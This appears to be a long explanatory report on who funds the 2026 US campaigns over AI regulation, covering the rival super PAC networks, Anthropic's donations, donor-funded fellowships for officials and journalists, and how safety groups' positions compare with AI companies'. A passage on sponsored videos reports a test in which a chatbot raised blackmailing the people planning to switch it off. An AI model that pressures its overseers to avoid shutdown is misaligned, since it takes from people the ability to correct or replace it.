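The closest match to the accusation involves a safety campaigner who was probably fake. Taylor Lorenz, a journalist who covers influencers, worked with Johnston to connect Build American AI to two anonymous accounts on X: "Doomers are dumb", which mocked people who worry about AI, and "John Doomer", which posed as one of them. According to Obsolete, "John Doomer" posted a picture of an assault rifle with the words "we don't call 911" two weeks before the attack on Altman's home. If Build American AI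 paid for both accounts, it secretly funded a supposed safety campaigner who made the real ones look dangerous.

Sources differ on how firm that connection is. The headline of the Tech Oversight Project's *Leading the Future Funding False-Flag Calls for Violence, Zombie Preemption Reemerges* treats the super PAC's funding as established, but the text describes the accounts only as tied to people connected with the super PAC. It adds that Jason Kwon, the OpenAI executive who had defended the subpoenas, helped spread the network's posts, though sharing them does not show that he or OpenAI paid for them.

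An agency working for Build American AI also offered influencers $5,000 per TikTok video warning about Chinese AI. Lorenz, whom the agency approached, reported the offer in WIRED. The group claims nearly a million "grassroots" supporters, whom Johnston says it recruited largely through paid advertising. People who answer an advertisement may be sincere supporters, but their number depends on the advertising budget as well as public opinion.

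A case involving TikTok differs from OpenAI's coalition because an established organisation received money. The Tech Oversight Project, citing internal documents reported by The New York Times, says TikTok paid the National PTA, an association of American parents and teachers, millions of dollars to hold events about online safety in schools. TikTok chose places in "sensitive political districts" to improve its image with sceptical lawmakers. ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, also builds AI models, but these payments concerned social media, and the National PTA is not an AI safety organisation.

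## Who pays for the election campaigns over AI regulation?

People and companies with money in AI paid for much of the campaigning for and against strict AI rules in the 2026 US midterm elections. Technology investors and OpenAI's president funded the largest network opposing strict rules. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, which campaigns for stricter ones. This is the clearest case of an AI company paying an AI safety group, although Anthropic barred the group from using the money to influence elections. Most of the group's other money comes from donors it has not named.

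### Two networks

Leading the Future, a super PAC launched in August 2025, supports light regulation and a single national law that would override state AI laws. It funds Think Big (its Democratic arm), American Mission (its Republican arm) and Build American AI (a 501(c)(4) group).

Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded the Public First network a few months later to oppose Leading the Future. Like Leading the Future, it has an arm for each party. Leading the Future is a super PAC that gives to a nonprofit. Public First Action, the rival network's nonprofit, instead gives to super PACs, so its donors can stay anonymous.

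Innovation Council Action belongs to neither network. Taylor Budowich, a former deputy chief of staff to President Trump, runs it to support the administration's approach to AI.

| Group | Legal form | Known donors | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future, Think Big, American Mission | Super PACs | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; Greg and Anna Brockman, $25 million | $75.8 million raised by about early July; just over $20 million left after the election |
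| Build American AI | 501(c)(4) | Leading the Future | No published total |
| Innovation Council Action | 501(c)(4) | None named | Plans to spend $100 million |
| Public First Action | 501(c)(4) | Anthropic, $40 million | More than $80 million raised by 30 June |
| Public First, Jobs and Democracy, Defending Our Values | Super PACs | Public First Action; Anthropic staff, $3.36 million; Michael Cohen, $500,000 | $20.8 million spent by about early July |

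The midsummer figures for the super PACs come from Citation Needed, the writer Molly White's project tracking the technology industry's political money. The post-election figures come from Stan (2026), *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, which puts AI super PACs' total spending at $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. Leading the Future once claimed to have raised $125 million, but that figure probably included pledges. The Brockmans pledged $50 million and gave $25 million.

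More than a quarter of the $79 million went on one primary in New York City. Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act on AI safety, was running for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First about $15 million for him, according to Stan. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) gives a slightly lower total of $21.3 million. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Early in the race, Leading the Future's spokesman, Josh Vlasto, had called Bores a tool of the effective altruism movement (Weigel, 2025, *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*). Bores replied that his opponents were "searching for a boogeyman".

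Both networks then became more cautious. Sledge found that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. Leading the Future's largest expense in such a race was $4.8 million to support Darline Graham, a Republican in South Carolina, who lost. WYSU (2026) reported in June that the super PAC had also funded a committee for Byron Donalds, a Republican running for governor of Florida.

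Voters could easily have missed that the ads had anything to do with AI. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, examined more than 300 online video campaigns. In Utah, Think Big praised a Democrat who "fought back against MAGA", while in Texas another AI-funded ad praised a Republican as a "MAGA warrior".

### Anthropic's $40 million

Anthropic (2026) announced on 12 February that it had given its first $20 million to the nonprofit Public First Action. It said it hoped the group would promote transparency about the most powerful models, a federal framework for AI, controls on chip exports, and rules aimed at biological weapons and cyberattacks. It also wanted the group to oppose any federal law that overrode state laws without putting stronger safeguards in their place. The announcement did not mention any limit on using the money in elections.

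Journalists assumed that Anthropic had not restricted its donation from being used in federal elections. Bloomberg Government's headline was *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). That spring Transformer, a publication about AI policy, asked whether the gift complied with the law that bans federal contractors from making political contributions. The company disclosed only after this that it had "restricted its donation from being used to influence federal elections", as Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* reports. Anthropic may therefore have restricted the donation as much because of the law as on principle.

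Anthropic gave the second $20 million on 22 July. This time it published the condition, which now barred the use of either gift in state and local elections as well as federal ones. The company had also expanded its policy aims, and now wanted governments to be able to check companies' safety claims, fine the companies, and slow or block the release of a model that could cause a catastrophe.

Anthropic also discussed its political activity in its S-1, the document it filed on 26 October for investors in its share offering. *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) quotes the main passages. The company said it had taken part in politics through "contributions, advocacy, or support of political organizations" and would probably continue. It warned that this could bring "political backlash", and that the rules it advocates could slow its growth relative to competitors. Companies list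 almost every risk they can think of in such documents, so the warning is not a forecast. The quoted passages give no recipient or amount.

Nobody has published an account of how Public First Action spent Anthropic's money. Five days before the second gift, the group launched a $15 million project to build support for AI safeguards among conservatives (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*). That kind of work easily fits the condition. In an earlier advertisement, the group told viewers that New Jersey "needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and asked them to phone him in support of AI safeguards. It is less clear whether this fits. Tax rules don't necessarily treat the advertisement as election activity, because it doesn't tell anyone how to vote, but praising a congressman by name in an election year could help him win.

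### Applying the four tests

The $40 million payment is close to the maximum that AI companies could have given to outside safety work in 2025 through all their known programmes. Reuters (2026), in *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group*, describes Public First Action as advocating for "mitigating major AI risks", so it is an AI safety organisation in the ordinary sense. AI companies therefore do now pay at least one such group.

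Anthropic announced both gifts itself. But for about two months, neither Anthropic nor Public First Action disclosed the condition on the first gift, even as newspapers described it wrongly. Transformer argues that the confusion helped Public First Action, because politicians and donors believed that a very rich company was ready to pay for its election campaigns. Their silence was a failure of disclosure, even though the condition made the gift look less political.

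There is less evidence that Anthropic controls the group. No source reports that the company has a seat on its board or a veto over its work. The group also depends less on Anthropic than Citation Needed implies by calling the company the network's chief funder. *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (Axios, 2026) reported that total on 30 June. If it doesn't include Anthropic's July gift, the company had supplied about a quarter of the money by then and at most 40 percent afterwards. Losing 40 percent of its income would still hurt the group, and it has good reason to hope for a third gift.

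Nothing suggests that the money changed the group's conduct. Its founders set it up to oppose Leading the Future before Anthropic gave anything, and its policies resembled Anthropic's from the start. The gift therefore looks like support for an ally, but nobody has yet seen what the group would do if its cause conflicted with Anthropic's position. A bill on which Anthropic and other safety campaigners disagreed would be a better test of whether the money influences the group.

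The restriction is also weaker than it sounds, because money that can pay only for education frees other money for elections. A 501(c)(4) group may not make election campaigning its main activity, which lawyers usually take to mean that campaigning must account for less than half of its spending. Suppose a group has $60 million from various donors, so it can spend just under $30 million on elections. If a company gives it another $40 million for education only, the group has $100 million and can spend just under $50 million of the other donors' money on elections. The company's donation allows $20 million more in campaigning without paying for any of it. Public First Action may have stayed well below the limit, and according to Transformer, the law might force it to.

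### How a donor disappears

An anonymous donation can reach an election advertisement legally in a few steps:

1. A donor gives $1 million to a 501(c)(4) group, whose public tax return leaves out donors' names.
2. The group mixes the gift with its other income and spends most of the total on education, polling or lobbying.
3. It gives $400,000 to a super PAC.
4. The super PAC reports to the Federal Election Commission that it received $400,000 from the group.
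5. The super PAC buys an advertisement, which names the super PAC as its sponsor.
6. A voter looks up the super PAC and finds the group's name, but no public record leads from there to the donor.

Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* showed that Public First Action had sent at least $5.5 million to its super PACs in this way. Transformer inferred that the money came from other donors, because Anthropic was the group's only publicly known donor and had forbidden this use of its money. It called the arrangement ironic, since the group lists "Accountability and Transparency" as its top demand of AI companies. At the time, Public First Action was the only one of the three AI-related 501(c)(4) groups sending money to super PACs.

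Public First Action told Transformer that its general policy is not to comment on donors. Its spokesperson, Anthony Rivera-Rodriguez, didn't answer the criticism but said the group was speaking up for the public in an election that "anti-regulatory voices are trying to buy". Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at Berkeley who openly gave $500,000 to a super PAC, said that using a nonprofit to conceal donors "seems pretty standard". He is right about Washington, but a group that asks an industry to be more open than the law requires can expect to be asked to do the same.

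The group could have argued, more convincingly, that someone who works at an AI company might reasonably fear being on a donor list, because OpenAI had demanded full lists from several of its nonprofit critics in 2025. But Build American AI's donors could also cite fear of harassment.

The $5.5 million is only part of the money whose donors are unknown. About $50 million of the $80 million remains after subtracting Anthropic's first gift and everything the three super PACs had reported raising by about early July. Public records don't show whether the donors were philanthropists with no connection to the industry or shareholders in Anthropic or one of its competitors.

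Even named donors can become known only after the vote. The Washington Examiner (2026), in *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC*, found Dario Amodei's May donation to the Public First super PAC in filings released in mid-July. By then, Bores had already lost his June primary.

Leading the Future does better on this point because it names its donors, with minor exceptions. Perplexity, an AI search company that may not spend on elections because it is a federal contractor, gave $100,000 through a legally separate company called Perplex AI. The super PAC is less open about where its money goes. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises findings by The Intercept that the network routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog alleges that this broke the disclosure rules, and Leading the Future did not respond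 to The Intercept's questions. If the corporations passed the money on to others, the public cannot see who did the work. That matters because the network has already admitted that one of its vendors used the fake news site Acutus, though it says the vendor did so without its knowledge.

### Videos about China

Build American AI was behind the $5,000-per-video offers to influencers that Taylor Lorenz exposed in May 2026. According to Obsolete, an employee of SM4, the marketing agency running the campaign, told her the aim was to present China's progress in AI as a serious risk to Americans' safety and well-being. Viewers who worry about China may be more willing to accept that American companies need light rules, as Leading the Future tells politicians.

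If an influencer accepts, the money can go from Brockman or Andreessen to Leading the Future, which reports the gift, and then to Build American AI. Build American AI hires an agency, which pays the influencer, who speaks to viewers as though sharing a personal opinion. Build American AI may also have undisclosed donors of its own. Election filings need not list the payments, because the videos discuss an issue rather than a candidate. Lorenz's account does not show how many influencers accepted. Safety donors have also paid content creators.

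### Is an executive's gift the company's money?

OpenAI says Greg Brockman's $25 million was a personal gift. In June it wrote that it does not direct the super PAC Leading the Future or have "visibility into their operations", and that no outside political group speaks for it. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon said that the super PAC and the company's policy team hold opposite views on some issues.

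Several facts make the separation look less clean:

- Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, took part in early conversations about the need to shape industry-friendly policy, and WIRED reported that he "helped set up" the super PAC. He says he has not been involved in running it since.
- Brockman told WIRED that his political donations serve OpenAI's founding mission.
- Vlasto, one of the super PAC's two leaders, had worked closely with Lehane on Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC.
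- Dave Kasten, a policy strategist in Washington, says congressional offices routinely describe Leading the Future's wishes as what "OpenAI wants".

The New York Times reporter Teddy Schleifer thinks donors give in a personal capacity so that their company can claim or disown the gift as it suits.

Brockman's retreat also suggests that his donation was not purely private, since he would not usually have to defend a private gift to employees. In the autumn he told staff that he had no plans to give the second $25 million, calling the matter "so much of a distraction", according to Stan (2026), in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*. Lovely (2026), in *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down*, used internal messages to show how colleagues had pressed him. But they may have objected only because outsiders kept blaming OpenAI for the donation.

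It is fair to call a gift company money only if the company supplied the money, repaid the donor or chose the recipient. There is no evidence that OpenAI did any of these for Brockman's gift. Lehane's part in creating the super PAC shows that OpenAI helped to start it, which is serious in itself, but doesn't show that OpenAI paid for it.

By the same rule, Amodei's $1 million is not Anthropic's money. Transformer's tracker of election filings lists other large gifts from Anthropic staff to the network's super PACs: $1,004,900 from Peter Lofgren, $600,000 from Jan Leike, $500,000 from Shauna Kravec and $250,000 from Nicholas Joseph. Staff gave the network about $3.36 million in all, including Amodei's gift and a small one from another researcher. Daniel Ziegler gave another $790,000 to Dream NYC, a separate super PAC supporting Bores. One government accountability group said Dream NYC's close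 ties to the Bores campaign raised concerns about illegal coordination.

If Brockman's involvement makes Leading the Future OpenAI's super PAC, then Amodei's makes Public First Anthropic's. The case against Anthropic is stronger in one respect, because the company itself funds the Public First network. The company's money pays for public education and may not be spent on the election work, which its chief executive and staff fund instead. No source shows that anyone planned this division, and it would be legal for each of them to give separately. The case against OpenAI is stronger in other respects, because Brockman gave more than seven times as much as the Anthropic staff combined, and no Anthropic executive is known to have helped set up Public First.

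Executives at the same company also don't all donate to the same causes. Shultz (2026), in *Anthropic’s Billionaire Co-Founder Completes Conservative Rebrand*, reports that Tom Brown has begun donating to Republican causes. He could be acting from personal conviction or trying to improve Anthropic's relations with the White House.

AnthroPAC is closer to a company's own political fund. Anthropic set it up in April to give to candidates of both parties, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026). Employees can give up to $5,000 each a year and had given $360,074 by the tracker's count. Although the money is their own, the fund exists to make the company's contributions, so under the rule above its gifts count as Anthropic's.

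Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million from AI companies, their leaders and investors to political groups connected with the industry. It does not try to separate companies from executives, and it treats OpenAI and Anthropic as parts of one operation. This is a sensible way to measure how much of the election the industry paid for, but it is less useful for deciding what the industry wanted, since the two networks spent millions opposing each other over Bores.

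## Do safety donors pay for officials, journalists and influencers, and is it disclosed?

Donors who worry about AI pay for some congressional staff, journalists and video creators. Most of the traceable money comes from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, through Coefficient Giving. The two largest programmes are the Horizon Institute's fellowships in government and the Tarbell Center's fellowships in newsrooms, and no AI company appears among their recorded funders. Both organisations acknowledge their main donor, but some newsrooms have not told their readers about this funding.

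### Horizon's fellows in Washington

The Horizon Institute for Public Service trains people with technical knowledge and pays them to work in government offices and think tanks. It grew out of a fellowship that Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, named after itself. Open Philanthropy recorded a grant of $2,869,940 for the 2022 class. Remco Zwetsloot, who ran the project and now helps lead Horizon, said in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) that the foundation agreed to incubate the fellowship because he had no charity of his own at first.

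Fellows take about ten weeks of part-time training, then talk to offices that might want them. If both sides agree, Horizon pays the fellow to work there full time for a year or two. Most fellows had a base salary of $105,000 in 2023, and recent graduates got $70,000.

That October, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Lazzaro (2023), summarising the story for Fortune, said the foundation had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic and was "covertly wielding influence across Washington". The foundation did have such ties, since it had promised OpenAI $30 million and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic. But "covertly" is too strong, because the first fellowship carried the foundation's name and Horizon lists its fellows on its website. A voter who met a fellow in a senator's office would still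 have had to look them up to learn about the funding.

Zwetsloot replied that fellows and their host offices decide what the fellows work on. He said Horizon takes no policy positions and refuses money from donors who want to influence particular policies. But Horizon chooses the fellows and what they learn in training, which could matter a lot in an office where nobody else understands AI. There is some evidence that it doesn't choose only people with similar views. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* counts nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, and notes that some fellows have published essays against apocalyptic views of AI.

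Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, considers it a conflict of interest for fellows to work on policies that matter to their funders. The Examiner quotes him as objecting that the AI industry is "inserting its staffers into Congress", but the newspaper added the word "industry" in brackets, and the industry was not paying the fellows. Some fellows did come straight from large AI companies, and Zwetsloot had worked for OpenAI as a contractor for a few months. He said some former employees are quite critical of the companies because of what they saw there.

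A bill that a fellow had changed to suit a donor would be much better evidence. The Examiner's main candidate is the GAIN AI Act, which would give American buyers priority over foreign ones for the best chips. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican who had hosted a Horizon fellow, introduced it in August 2025. His office did not respond when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped to shape the bill, though an office that accepts a free employee ought to be able to answer that. Effective altruists tend to support limits on chip exports, but so do people who worry about China's military, and Banks could easily have written the same bill without a fellow.

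Horizon's funding has become harder to trace. Good Ventures gave it $11.8 million in 2023. For 2024, Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* lists $7.5 million from the National Philanthropic Trust and $3.4 million from Vanguard Charitable. Both manage donor-advised funds, so the tax records do not identify the original donors. According to the directory fundsforNGOs, Horizon says it accepts no government or corporate money, but outsiders cannot check this for the $10.9 million that came through these two organizations.

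The programme continued despite the bad publicity, and in May 2026 Horizon was recruiting for both the fellowship and a separate career programme (Horizon, 2026). Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* reports that every fellow who had finished by the time of its review stayed in policy or public service.

### RAND and the Biden order

In December 2023 Politico reported that the RAND Corporation, a research institute with grants from Open Philanthropy, had helped to write President Biden's executive order on AI. Senator Ted Cruz made the fullest version of the charge in a letter to RAND's president, Jason Matheny, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published. He made four main points:

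- RAND staff gave the White House "substantial" written drafts. They worked especially on the section that required developers of powerful models to report their training and safety tests to the government.
- The order included all six recommendations that a RAND official had made to Congress the month before.
- Open Philanthropy gave RAND $16 million in 2023.
- Matheny was one of five members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company.

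Cruz concluded that the order would discourage innovation and "protect powerful and established AI companies".

The first two points are good evidence that RAND influenced the order. A RAND spokesperson said it contributed initial recommendations for some provisions. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023) quotes another reply, that RAND exists to research important topics and share that research. The congressional testimony partly supports that defence, because RAND had argued for the same policies in public.

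The money is weaker evidence. Open Philanthropy gave $5.5 million of the $16 million in April 2023, and Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation* dates the other $10.5 million to October. Biden signed the order on 30 October, so the larger gift can have paid for little of the drafting. Open Philanthropy let Matheny decide how to spend both gifts, saying that his earlier work on technology and security had impressed it. Cruz also wrongly called Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies". Its money came mainly from Moskovitz and Tuna, and it had given money to OpenAI, not received it.

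Matheny's position at Anthropic is the more serious problem. According to a September 2023 Anthropic announcement cited by Cruz, Matheny was on the trust at about the time his staff were helping to draft rules for Anthropic and its competitors. That would have been a conflict of interest even if RAND had never received a grant from Open Philanthropy.

Open Philanthropy gave RAND another $2.5 million in April 2024, according to Good Ventures, and later recorded $6 million for RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the funding continued with a further $2.5 million in May 2025, also listed by Good Ventures. These five gifts total $27 million.

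In a related case, the official's salary did not come from donors. Matheny worked in the White House in 2021 and 2022 and hired Benjamin Buchanan from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown University think tank that Matheny had founded. Open Philanthropy gave the think tank $97 million between 2019 and 2021. But *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (Washington Examiner, 2026) cites documents showing that the government reimbursed Georgetown every month for Buchanan's pay. Buchanan said he had followed all the ethics rules and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. He helped design the limits on chip exports to China, which Anthropic later asked the Trump administration to keep. The Examiner cautions that donors often choose people who already agree with them.

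### Reporters on a donor's salary

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism does for newsrooms roughly what Horizon does for government. It trains reporters for three months, then places them in a newsroom for nine. Tarbell's *Fellowship* pays $75,000 to $120,000, or up to $135,000 for experienced journalists. Tarbell tests and interviews applicants before the newsrooms do, so editors choose from a group Tarbell has already selected.

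Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* records $26 million in grants to the center since 2022. Coefficient Giving gave 89 percent and Jaan Tallinn 8 percent. No AI company is on the list. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* also lists the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools money from several donors, so a small amount could have come from AI company staff.

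Tarbell's executive director, Cillian Crosson, told the Washington Examiner that fellows and their newsrooms "maintain complete autonomy". Tarbell says it judges applicants on their journalism and understanding of AI, not their ideology. But its fundraising page on Manifund lists problems it wants to address, including journalists' scepticism that transformative AI could arrive within 20 years. A funder could pursue that aim by choosing reporters who take the possibility seriously, without assigning stories.

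The best-known dispute began in the autumn of 2025, when Tarbell's fellow at NBC News reported on OpenAI's legal demands to its nonprofit critics. One of those critics, the Future of Life Institute, had given money to Tarbell. Tani (2025) reported in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* that OpenAI complained privately to NBC, which then quietly added a note about the connection.

OpenAI's complaint was fair, and NBC should have published the note with the story. But OpenAI objected only to who had paid for the reporting, and the institute's $150,000 is less than 1 percent of Tarbell's recorded funding. Readers might have cared more that Tarbell's main donor had invested in Anthropic, OpenAI's competitor. Neither Tani nor the Examiner reports that the note mentioned this investment.

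Crosson told Tani it was "telling" that OpenAI was trying to discredit the reporting instead of answering its findings. Coefficient's communications director, Naina Bajekal, said the funder had no part in decisions about coverage. She is a former executive editor of TIME, which has hosted four fellows. People at Bloomberg, NBC and The Verge's parent company told Tani that fellows answer to the newsroom's editors, but would not discuss the arrangement on the record. The media ethics expert Tani approached declined to comment because of ties to one of the organisations involved.

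*Top media outlets fail to disclose who is bankrolling their AI reporters*, a Fox News report from August 2026, named TIME and The Verge as outlets that did not disclose the funding (Briceno, 2026). The table shows how disclosure has varied.

| Outlet | Connection with Tarbell | What it told its audience |
|---|---|---|
| NBC News | A fellow from September 2025 | Nothing at first, then a note about the Future of Life Institute |
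| TIME | Four fellows over several years | Nothing, according to Briceno |
| The Verge | A series of fellows | Nothing, according to Briceno |
| Semafor | A fellow for several weeks, who published nothing there | Tani mentioned the fellow in his article |
| Transformer | Tarbell runs it | Its ethics page names Coefficient as the main funder |

Transformer criticised Public First Action for not naming its donors. It names its own in its *Editorial standards and ethics*, which also points readers to a list of Tarbell's other funders.

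### Did the money change the news?

The Washington Examiner reviewed the 2025 fellows' articles and found that safety and regulation were among their most common topics. It listed stories about chatbots and self-harm, deepfakes, cheating, biased models and the energy use of data centres. Most of these are present harms, which critics such as Nicolas Kayser-Bril accuse the safety movement of ignoring. The review did not compare the fellows with other AI reporters at the same outlets, so readers cannot tell from it whether Tarbell made coverage more negative or editors just like negative stories. The Examiner acknowledges that negative headlines attract more readers.

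The newspaper returned to the subject in September 2026, when Crozier described the supporters of groups that warn about AI as Anthropic's allies. The description is fair for an early investor like Moskovitz, but it implies that the coverage helps Anthropic. Tani found that fellows had written articles critical of both Anthropic and OpenAI, and some that were positive about AI. Crosson's 2025 statement to the newspaper about autonomy answers the charge that donors control stories, but not the charge that they choose sympathetic reporters.

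Tarbell now pays news organisations directly. Tani (2026), in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*, reported that it would spend $10 million by the end of 2027. The first grant is $480,000 for *Machine Gods*, an NPR video podcast presented by Kevin Roose and Casey Newton, according to Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027*. NPR is also getting another $250,000. Creative Writing News lists Newton among the journalists who judge applications for Tarbell's smaller reporting grants. Nothing suggests that he judged his own show's grant, but listeners should know that he has judged applications for the organisation that funds his show.

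AI companies pay newsrooms too. OpenAI is giving $10 million, half of it in product credits, to a fellowship programme run by the Lenfest Institute, which supports local journalism. OpenAI is the only funder of this round (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *OpenAI adds another $10 million to Lenfest AI fellowships*). OpenAI is therefore openly paying for fellows in some newsrooms after complaining about Tarbell's money in another. A newsroom that depends on OpenAI's credits should tell readers so when it covers OpenAI, just as NBC should have disclosed the Tarbell money.

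### Paying for videos

Some safety groups have also begun to pay people with large online audiences. ControlAI, a British campaign group, got just over 8,000 views across all the videos on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026. One paid collaboration with a creator got 1.6 million views, and an episode of Hank Green's science programme SciShow that the group sponsored got 1.8 million. These figures come from The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, which also reports that the Future of Life Institute has funded 30 projects and plans to spend $100,000 a month.

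The Frame Fellowship, an eight-week course in Berkeley, offers creators support and training. While they take part, 60 percent of their content has to be about AI's effects on society. Videos about jobs count, and one fellow, Janet Oganah, mostly discusses AI and work. The rule doesn't dictate what opinions fellows express, but viewers would still want to know why a favourite creator is suddenly talking about AI. The Inquirer does not report whether fellows have to tell them.

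Sponsorship doesn't necessarily change what a creator believes. Green said he leans towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us" and wants viewers to hear a range of views. ControlAI still got its message to 1.8 million viewers through a programme they trusted.

Online audiences can also reward alarming content without a donor's help. Drew Spartz, who runs a channel about AI safety, made a video about a test in which an Anthropic chatbot raised the idea of blackmailing people who planned to switch it off. The video flopped until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a detail from deep in Anthropic's paper. It then reached 10 million views.

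The institute spends donor money, mostly from Vitalik Buterin. The Inquirer does not identify who funds ControlAI or Frame. The known sponsorships are more open than Build American AI's offers to influencers, because ControlAI's founder and Green both discussed theirs with a reporter. But viewers may not read the newspaper, so the video itself needs to name the sponsor. A disclosure can be as short as the one sentence in the Inquirer's article about The Washington Post's content partnership with OpenAI.

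### Who started Humans First?

Humans First organises small public meetings and asks politicians to refuse money from AI companies and their investors. Its leaders include Amy Kremer, a co-founder of Women for Trump, and Alexander McCoy, who helped organise events for Kamala Harris's presidential campaign. NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI* describes a meeting of about 75 people in a Manhattan church. During the meeting, David Sacks shared an article attacking the group, and his post drew more than 21 million views.

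The conservative writer Jordan Schachtel argued in the article that people from the Center for AI Safety had founded Humans First as a kind of Trojan horse to win over conservatives. He thought they had recruited Joe Allen, who covered AI for Steve Bannon's podcast, to make the group look credible. Allen replied, "I have not been head-hunted and stooged," and said nobody could tell him what to say. The center denied that effective altruism was behind the project, writing that the less influence the movement had on AI safety, "the better".

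Neither reply contradicts Schachtel's basic claim that the center helped start the group. Jeremy Ornstein, one of the organisers, confirmed to NBC that the center had incubated Humans First and lent it money, which the group planned to repay from individual donations. Schachtel's evidence of deception is much weaker. Kremer and Allen were well-known conservatives before they joined, and a group that wants both parties' support has a reason to recruit from both.

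The loan probably came mostly from donor money, since Good Ventures is the center's largest known donor and OpenAI's nonprofit has given it little. It would be strange for an AI company to pay for a campaign that aims to make the company's own political donations unwelcome.

Humans First wants to be a grassroots movement, and people deciding whether to join would reasonably want to know that an established nonprofit helped create it. Ornstein was open about this with NBC. At the church, he told the audience, "That's our movement." NBC does not report whether anyone there mentioned the loan.

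## Do safety groups take the positions that AI companies want?

AI companies disagree, so no group could give all of them what they want. On the main bills of 2024 and 2025, safety groups usually opposed OpenAI, Google and Meta and were closer to Anthropic. In the autumn of 2026 many of them opposed Anthropic too, first over a bill it had drafted and then over its stock market listing. Others stayed out of the dispute over the listing. The head of one safety group says some of those kept quiet to protect their funding or relationships, but he has not named them.

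### Five disputes

SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans and be able to shut the models down. It would also have let the state sue over catastrophes caused by carelessness. Governor Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed SB 53, which was limited mainly to disclosure and incident reporting. Between the veto and the signing of SB 53, Congress considered a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop the idea, but the industry has kept asking for a national law that overrides state ones.

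Anthropic's draft bill, which leaked in October 2026, would override some state laws and let the federal government ask a court to block a dangerous model. Calls to slow AI down range from a ban on building superintelligence to companies slowing down together.

| Measure | AI safety groups | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (2024) | Encode and the political arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored it | Asked for weaker enforcement, then gave cautious support | Opposed it |
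| SB 53 (2025) | Encode co-sponsored it | Endorsed it | Did not endorse it; wanted companies that follow federal or European rules to count as compliant |
| Federal override of state laws | Opposed the ten-year ban; some would accept an override in return for a strong federal law | Opposed the ban; would accept an override in return for a strong federal law | Asked for an override in 2025 |
| Anthropic's draft bill (2026) | Encode and others attacked it | Wrote it, then promised changes | No known position |
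| Slowing or pausing AI | PauseAI and ControlAI want binding limits; many research groups take no position | Its chief executive wants companies to slow down together | Its chief scientist signed a call to slow down |

The early rows are hard to explain if safety groups work for the industry as a whole. Google and Meta joined OpenAI in opposing SB 1047, so the bill's sponsors were fighting most of the companies that supposedly benefit from fear of AI.

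Anthropic's record on these bills is more mixed. It asked legislators to remove from SB 1047 the state's power to sue before any harm had happened, and after the bill was amended, it told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. According to *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026), the Center for AI Safety now accuses the company of lobbying to weaken safety bills. In a reply reprinted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), however, Dario Amodei said the company had argued for a stronger version of SB 53 than the one that passed. Both accounts could be right, since they concern different bills.

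AI company leaders and campaigners both talk about slowing down, but they want different things. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the July statement by AI company employees, had 1,134 signatures by the 28th, including 533 from Anthropic's staff and 330 from OpenAI's. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed. But Amodei wants the companies to slow down together. Nolan reports that the protesters outside Anthropic's offices in November demanded a ban on recursive self-improvement, which means using AI systems to build more powerful ones without human direction. Such a ban would stop Anthropic from doing something it regards as central to its future.

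### The leaked bill

Politico published Anthropic's draft on 16 October. The company had been showing it quietly to members of Congress, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, sets out how the government could block a model:

1. The danger must be foreseeable and imminent.
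2. It must threaten more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people.
3. It must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.
4. The Commerce Department must take the case to a federal court. No other agency could suspend a model.

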